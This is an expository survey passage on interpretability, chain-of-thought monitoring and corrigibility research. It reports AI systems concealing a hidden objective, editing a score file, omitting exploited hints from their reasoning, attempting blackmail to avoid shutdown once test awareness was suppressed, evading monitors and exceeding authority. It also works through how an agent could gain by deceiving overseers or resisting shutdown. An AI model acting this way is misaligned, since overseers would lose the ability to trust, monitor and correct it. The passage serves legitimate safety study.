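### Correlation and intervention

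A probe or a feature shows that activity inside the network correlates with a concept, but the network may not use that activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the study by Gurnee and colleagues, compares unused activity to a scoreboard, which shows who is winning, although changing its numbers would not change the result of the game.

Researchers can rule out the possibility that a model's internal activity merely reflects its output by changing that activity and checking whether the output changes. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the internal pattern for "soccer" was strong. They replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered "rugby".

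Another experiment shows that correlation can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. With a Spanish passage, they could read the word "Spanish" from the activations whatever the task was. They then swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked the model to name the language, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A researcher using only a probe would have found the pattern in every task and might have concluded that it always controlled the model's choice of language.

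Interventions need controls too, because any large disturbance may change what a network does. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared some of their interventions with random or equally large changes in other directions.

### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow the series of causes that leads from a prompt to a model's answer. Two Anthropic papers of March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), describe the method and apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first train a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose features imitate what the network's layers compute, rather than only describing what a layer contains. They then run a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later ones. They drop the weak connections and group similar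 features by hand to produce a diagram called an attribution graph. Finally, they change features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently reached "Austin" in two steps, rather than simply recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

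Other graphs showed that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word were active before it began the second line. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway for the rough size of the sum and another for the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take this as a sign that a model's account of its arithmetic has little to do with how it got the result. They note that people also invent explanations for their own behaviour.

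The published graphs show cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers one prompt, takes hours of expert work even when the prompt is short, and does not show why the network attended to one earlier word rather than another. An auditor could use circuit tracing to investigate a suspicious answer, but not to check a million conversations.

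### The "global workspace" study

The method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 is much cheaper to apply. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it identifies the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. The calculation uses slopes, as training does:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a table showing how much each number in h_final changes relative to a small change in each number in h_ℓ. The researchers averaged this table over 1,000 prompts because, in any single prompt, a pattern might lead to a word only due to the context. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's normal procedure for turning its last layer into words,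 which produces a ranked list.

With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contained "spider" partway through the network, although neither the prompt nor the answer included the word. Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a related experiment, where one swap had to work for many different questions about the same thing, failures were concentrated in cases where the original concept was barely present in the list. The lens may miss concepts that the model represents in some other form.

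These word patterns make up a small part of the activity but have a larger effect on the model's answers than their size suggests. Typically about 25 are active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers split the representation of a concept into the part made of word patterns, with 6–7% of the variation, and the remaining 93% or so. Swapping the word-pattern part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

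When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest word patterns altogether, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell nearly to zero. They compare the patterns to the "global workspace" from a theory in neuroscience, a limited store of information that many parts of the brain can use. Whether or not the comparison holds, an auditor could examine a model's deliberate planning without first understanding the whole network if that planning depends on a small part that people can read as words.

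Most of these experiments used Claude models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect, so independent replication on an open-weight model is valuable. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on such a model, and the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues includes his replication.

### Auditing games

An interpretability method can produce convincing explanations and still miss what an auditor needs to find. To test for this, researchers train a model with a hidden fault and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit fictitious biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One of these was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit the biases and to conceal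 that it was doing so.

Four teams who had not been told the model's objective then tried to find it. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is good evidence that access matters for an audit, but weaker evidence that interpretability tools help, because the three successful teams could also search the training data, where the fictitious biases were written out.

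Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. At the start of the model's answers, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of this model's answers to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". It showed almost none of these words in a normal version of the model.

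In both tests the researchers knew the fault and counted words chosen to match it. An auditor who didn't know the fault would have seen "reward" and "bias" in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have overlooked them. So far, the tests show only that the lens can help confirm an existing suspicion about a planted objective, which is easier than giving an auditor reason to suspect one.

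Results from models that were not deliberately corrupted are closer to a real audit. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it in a test to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but did so in none of 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed word patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", which reflect a model's recognition that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). With these patterns suppressed, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Auditors who read only its answers would have judged the model too favourably.

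Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their lens is enough to monitor a model. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. A list containing "blackmail" and "refuse" could reflect a decision to blackmail someone or a decision to refuse. A harmful habit that training has made automatic might not involve the word patterns the lens detects, just as continuing a Spanish text did not.

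### What interpretability has not solved

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues from many institutions, explains that researchers have no agreed account of the features they are looking for. A larger autoencoder trained on the same network often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and nobody knows which version, if either, matches the parts that the network uses.

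Autoencoders also leave much unexplained. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's copies, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had failed to copy whatever separates GPT-4 from that weaker model, and an autoencoder could well miss a capable system's most worrying abilities too.

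Sharkey and colleagues also think researchers have too often treated descriptions such as "this feature represents deception" as conclusions when they are hypotheses. The texts that activate a feature most strongly may suggest one meaning while its many weaker activations have another. For most networks, researchers have no known correct explanation to check theirs against, which is why models with planted faults are so useful. Sharkey and colleagues also call for methods that beat simpler ones on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders failed this kind of test at Google DeepMind two months after the survey.

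### Do models mention the hints they use?

A chain of thought can be read without these tools, but it may not reflect what determined the answer. Researchers call it faithful if it does. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, or the answer key in the question's hidden data. If the model switched to the answer the hint pointed to, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

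Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Claude's unfaithful chains were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

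The experiment intervenes on the model from the outside, and it shows that a chain of thought with no sign of misconduct is weak evidence that none occurred. Chains of thought can still be useful, however. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need the text as working memory when it plans a long and difficult task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws this distinction and reports that models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning when the task required them to write it out.

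Evidence from inside the network supports this. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the word patterns, Claude did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer directly, but its performance fell far less if it could write out the steps. They conclude that written steps can replace part of the internal workspace, so the model does some of its reasoning for problems of this kind in the text.

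### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for safety. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect relevant behaviour from a model's chain of thought or actions. A model that leaves out half of its reasoning is still monitorable if it writes "I will edit the score file" before doing so.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025 by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, called the chance to monitor models' written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. The group of about 40 researchers came from AI companies, universities and other institutions, and Gizmodo notes that it included several people from OpenAI, among them its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nobody designed chains of thought to inform supervisors, and the paper lists ways the benefit could disappear. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a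 model's reasoning readable. Penalising objectionable reasoning may remove it from the text without changing the behaviour. New designs might also let models do more of their reasoning internally. The paper asks developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding on deployment.

Fourteen months later, OpenAI published such a measurement in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In the standard tests, Astra carried out a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. Some questions resembled the 2025 hint tests and asked whether a change in the situation had influenced Astra's answer. The score combined the share of real cases that the monitor caught with the share of other cases that it correctly cleared, so flagging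 everything would not improve a monitor's score.

A monitor given only the chain of thought performed worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. A monitor given only the actions performed better with Astra, and one given everything performed worse overall. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed with longer chains, except on a set of health questions built around a patient's opinion. On those questions, the testers' change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change.

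Astra is also better at controlling the form of its chain of thought. Testers gave models problems with an added instruction about the reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI calls this "CoT controllability", meaning the model's control over its own reasoning text, which works against people's control over the model. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, apparently mainly on tasks it could complete without written reasoning.

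Models can do more and more tasks without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve half the time without written reasoning, expressing difficulty as a length of time. The result was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors. Still, if a model can solve problems eight times as hard by this measure without writing anything down, the argument that models must write down difficult reasoning applies only to harder tasks than before.

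Outside auditors may see only summaries of a model's reasoning. In the institute's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. A model can therefore be much less transparent to an auditor than to its developer.

OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its chain of thought increased. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly train the model on the content of the chain, and quite confident that a change in architecture is not the cause. Fortune (2026) still reported concerns about the architecture. Astra uses looped transformers, networks that can pass data through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher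 who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Both are fair points about this model's risk, but they do not explain the decline in the standard tests, where nobody had told Astra to hide anything. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought, and is investigating activation monitoring as one option. That would make safety depend more on interpretability, which is less mature than chain-of-thought monitoring.

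### Ambitious interpretability and its critics

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for much more interpretability research in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He reasoned that behavioural tests cannot settle whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would behave well in them. In his view, developers also need evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour, comparable to a brain scan. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, but he feared that extremely capable systems might arrive before then. He wanted researchers at other companies and universities to join the work.

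Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability is a mistaken goal. They compare large networks to complex systems such as the weather, whose behaviour nobody can reduce to a short account of their parts. They think an explanation simple enough for a person to follow would leave out most of what the network does. In their view, years of investment have produced little of practical use, and they would rather study the network's representations at a higher level, without first identifying every small component.

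Nanda (2025) makes a narrower objection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He works on interpretability and wants the research to continue, but he doubts that it can give high confidence that a model is safe, because the tools make errors and researchers cannot prove that they haven't missed something. He would use it as one safeguard alongside behavioural tests and monitoring.

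The disagreement depends largely on where dangerous reasoning takes place in a network. If it is spread over millions of components, Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that a partial explanation will miss it. If it passes through a small readable part, a partial explanation may be enough. The 2026 experiments suggest that multi-step reasoning passes through such a part, while well-practised behaviour is more spread out. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is close to what the critics recommend because it reads high-level concepts and skips most of the mechanism. Amodei's target of reliable detection remains some way off. Gurnee and colleagues offer the lens as a way to flag transcripts for review that takes little compute, which is useful but much less than he asked for.

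### Enough transparency for a deployment decision

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs evidence about a specific claim, such as that the model has no hidden objective, and needs to know how often the method that produced the evidence fails. A complete explanation of the network is not necessary for this decision.

Suppose that one in ten models of some type has a hidden objective, and that an audit detects 90% of these and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective and the audit misses 10 of them. It passes 910 models in all, so a model that passes still has a 10 in 910, or 1.1%, chance of having a hidden objective. If the audit detects only half of the cases, the chance is 50 in 950, or 5.3%, which is not much better than the 10% before the audit. A developer who doesn't know an audit's detection rate can therefore learn very little from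 a clean result.

The detection rate would have to be estimated from auditing games with many different planted faults and teams that do not know what they are looking for. One game with four teams is not enough. Even a rate measured this way would probably be too optimistic, because faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find than those researchers plant. The auditors should also confirm their main explanations by intervention, state which kinds of computation their method cannot read, and repeat the audit on the version the developer will release.

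The required rate depends on the use. A company could release a translation program for tourists without understanding much about how it works, because users notice most of its errors and the errors do little damage. Releasing an agent that can change a power grid's software requires much stronger evidence, because its first serious failure might do great damage.

Monitoring the chain of thought needs a similar threshold, a minimum share of harmful actions that the monitor must catch, including when the model is trying to hide them. OpenAI has accepted the principle. It says it will not let monitoring degrade "beyond a limit", which it has not specified, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

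## Research on controllability: correction, oversight and proof

Monitoring can show people that a system is doing something harmful, but they must then be able to stop and correct it. Unlike ordinary software, a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to resist, because it is less likely to achieve the goal once somebody has switched it off or given it a different goal. It may have this reason even without an instinct for survival. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone turns it off on the way.

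Researchers try to design systems without this incentive, to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and to prove mathematically that a system will behave safely. Some theorists think full control of advanced AI is impossible.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the default incentive to resist. At a minimum, a corrigible system:

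- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A system could obey every command to shut down and still not be corrigible, for example if it hid evidence that would have led someone to give a shutdown command.

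Soares and colleagues studied a simplified version with a single shutdown button. Their agent has a utility function, which scores every outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. It gets one score for its normal work and another for shutting down after the programmers press the button, and the difficulty is choosing the second score.

Suppose an agent values its normal work at 10 and being shut down at 0, and its programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button. If the agent is honest, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it gives up 1 point of work to deceive them, the chance falls to 10% and its expected value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it deceives them. If the agent values being shut down at 20, honesty gives it 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. But if it gives up 1 point of work to alarm the programmers, the chance rises to 90% and its expected value is 0.1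 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent in this position might deliberately do harm so that people shut it down.

If shutting down is worth 10, the same as the work, then honesty is worth 10, deception 9.1 and alarm 9.9. The agent has no reason to interfere with the button or to protect it. A corrigible system should repair a broken button, but this agent would not spend even a little effort on doing so. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception do not solve the problem either, because the agent would still have reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalties miss. They found no utility function that met all their requirements.

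Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown an AI system's only final goal. Such a system would have less reason to acquire power, and an unexpected shutdown could warn developers that it had gained a dangerous ability. The obvious risk is that the system would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson think developers can overcome this.

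### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions that would give a system a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the switch. The person knows how good or bad the action would be.

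Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action if it were good and stop it if it were bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because the person's choice contains information the robot lacks.

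Now suppose the robot is 90% confident that the action is worth +10, and the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring gains 10 if the action is good and the person allows it, and loses 20 if the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake. Deferring is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, so the robot no longer defers.

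| Robot's confidence in +10 | Person's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0% | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 90% | 30% | 7 | 0 | 5.7 |

The robot ignores the switch only when it is highly confident and the person is unreliable. At 90% confidence, it defers as long as the person errs less than about 18% of the time. At 99%, the limit falls to about 2%. As a system becomes more confident, its supervisors have to be more accurate for it to keep deferring to them.

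Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a fully rational person, and that it gains if it considers both good and bad results possible. If the person is less rational, the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants may not be enough to make it defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what the person communicates, and finds that the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

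A robot should not always defer to people. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident would also ignore people, and an observer might not be able to tell whether its confidence was justified.

The lesson for designers is to build systems with realistic uncertainty about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is too uncertain about this is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

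The game is also much simpler than real deployment. It consists of a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

Programming errors can also remove the incentive to defer, as Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. If programmers omit the possibility that an action does harm, the robot may be certain that the action is worth +10. Deferring to a person who errs 1% of the time is then worth only 9.9, so the robot ignores the person even if the action would actually be a disaster.

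Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty was enough. They imagined a system designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expected to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. It might learn which drugs satisfied people most and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from administering them. Learning more about satisfaction would give the system no reason to accept that satisfaction was the wrong goal.

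It is also unclear how to apply the result to large language models. The robot in the game has explicit probabilities and values, whereas a neural network has billions of learned weights. Nobody knows how to find a goal among those weights and make the network suitably uncertain about it.

### Whether current models accept correction

Developers can normally stop, retrain or withdraw the models they run without the models' cooperation, and the models usually follow instructions to stop. This is weaker than corrigibility, which requires a system to accept correction even when it could resist.

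The evidence is mixed on whether models stay within the scope people have authorised. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but in several incidents in 2026, agents exceeded their authority. An agent may do this because a forbidden shortcut is the easiest way to finish a task, even if it does not care about its own survival.

Good behaviour in tests may also depend on evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown only after Anthropic's researchers had suppressed that awareness. The conditions were artificial, so the experiment does not measure how often this would happen in real use, but it shows that a perfect score on a shutdown test can be misleading.

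An agent that stays within its authority in 99.9% of tasks will exceed it in about 1,000 of every million tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent can do before anyone stops it.

### Scalable oversight

A system that always defers to people is only as safe as their decisions about it. In the off-switch game, the person knows what an action is worth, but an engineer asked to approve 50,000 lines of computer-written code may not. Scalable oversight is research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

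One method is AI-assisted critique, in which a model points out possible flaws in another model's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critiques have helped people find faults in summaries and code, but that the critic models sometimes report faults that do not exist. Another method trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes.

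In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges. This could help the judge if a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a 300-page contract allows the supplier to cancel. If one model says it does not, the other can point to the cancellation clause on page 212, and the judge need only read that page.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in several experiments, judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges in consultancies made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Most chatbot users are in a similar position because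 they also hear from only one model.

The newest results suggest that the benefit of debate depends heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Debate helped people correct their judgments, but weaker models did not benefit in the same way.

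Debate can affect judges differently even when they start with similar accuracy. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The evidence for the fall is weaker, because a change at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if debate made no difference. Still, a developer should not assume that debate will help a judge without testing that judge.

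Weak judges may do better with formats less combative than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this format did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger judges. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find it easier to check an agreement than to choose between sophisticated arguments, whereas strong judges learn from the conflict. The comparison across judges used only one pair of models. Agreement could also mislead a weak judge if both models made the same mistake.

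The largest uncertainty is how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grows. Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used in chess; a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. At a fixed gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

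Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but each added step is another chance of failure. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of five steps succeeds only 59% of the time.

These experiments mostly measure whether a judge chooses the correct answer to a question the researchers can already answer. In real oversight, the answer may be unknown, and the supervised system may be trying to mislead the judge. A judge who is right 90% of the time is useful for sorting routine work but is not a sufficient safeguard against an action that could do irreversible damage.

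*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* aims to reduce the influence of persuasion. A user accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known upper limit on the chance that it passes a false claim. If there are five checks, the limit is 20% for each and they fail independently, a false claim has at most a 1 in 3,125 chance of passing all five. This works only for claims that people can break down into such checks.

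### Guaranteed safe AI

A mathematical proof could give much stronger assurance than a judge's opinion. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
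- The verifier produces evidence that people can check, such as a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide this assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, it will probably fail less than once per million miles in similar conditions. But once other drivers get used to these cars, they might drive more aggressively around them, and the estimate would no longer hold.

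A simple warehouse robot illustrates how a proof would work. The world model specifies that it travels at up to 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is therefore at most

speed² / (2 × braking) = 4 / 4 = 1 metre

The safety specification is that the robot must never hit a stationary obstacle. If it always brakes as soon as an obstacle is 1.5 metres away, a verifier can prove that it stops at least half a metre short.

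On a wet floor, however, the robot may brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It then needs 2 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at 1 metre per second. The proof is correct, but it applies only to a dry floor. This illustrates the main objection to guaranteed safe AI, which is that a proof about a model of the world does not guarantee what will happen in the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. They want the model to cover every potential effect relevant to safety and to err on the side of caution where feasible. The warehouse engineers could assume braking as weak as 0.5 metres per second squared and make the robot brake 4 metres from any obstacle. This would be safer but might make the robot useless in a crowded aisle. The engineers could also monitor the actual braking and stop the robot when it no longer matched the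 model, but this works only if the warning comes early enough.

The objection is more serious for a general-purpose chatbot. Its effects depend on what millions of people do after reading its answers, and nobody has an accurate mathematical model of that. The safety specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule against harming people would need formal definitions of harm and causation, which are difficult to provide in general. Proof is most promising for software and hardware, where engineers can describe the relevant conditions much more exactly.

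### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on this approach in 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs. Unlike the 2017 Asilomar principles, that requirement would have been a real condition of deployment.

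The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the project. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary capabilities anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

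Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the revised plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. Possible benefits include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

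The new plan depends on the fact that checking a result can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find the two prime factors of 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. Similarly, a powerful AI system could search for a proof that a program is secure, and a small, trusted program could check every step. People would not need to trust the AI system or understand how it found the proof.

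They would still have to trust the specification. Suppose it requires a program to return a list of numbers in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants people to have better tools for examining them.

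This work could make the systems around AI much safer, including the software that confines an agent. But a proof that an AI-written firewall is secure does not show that the model that wrote it is safe. ARIA's plan also includes methods for verifying systems that contain neural networks, such as a power grid controller, but such a controller has a far narrower task than a frontier model.

### Is full control impossible?

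In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and that safety researchers have assumed the opposite without proof. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligent system that repeatedly improves itself.

Yampolskiy illustrates different meanings of control with a self-driving car. If a passenger tells the car to stop, it could stop at once in the middle of the motorway, pull over at the first safe place, or drive to the nearest rest stop because it infers that the passenger needs a toilet. It could also decide, without any instruction, that the passenger would benefit from a visit to the gym. Each option leaves more to the car's judgment than the one before. Yampolskiy argues that neither keeping control nor handing it over provides both control and safety, because people who keep control may give foolish or malicious orders.

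This shows that controllability does not guarantee safety, but it does not show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy also holds that partial safety does not exist when humanity's survival is at stake. That standard is too strict for judging research, since reducing the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would be enormously valuable.

A more formal argument comes from computability theory, which studies what computers can and cannot calculate. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

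*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), a preprint of an article published in 2021, applies this result to harm. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it would harm people. For any program, we can build a new one that runs the original in isolation and then, if the original stops, carries out a harmful action. The new program does harm exactly when the original stops. The checker could therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

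The proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but a developer does not need one. A checker could instead approve only the programs it proves safe and reject the rest. It would reject some safe programs, but the theorem does not imply that it would ever approve a dangerous one.

Developers can also write programs that are easy to check. A program that only repeats a step ten times will obviously stop. Another program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop only when it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists. An engineer who needs a program that stops can avoid writing the second kind.

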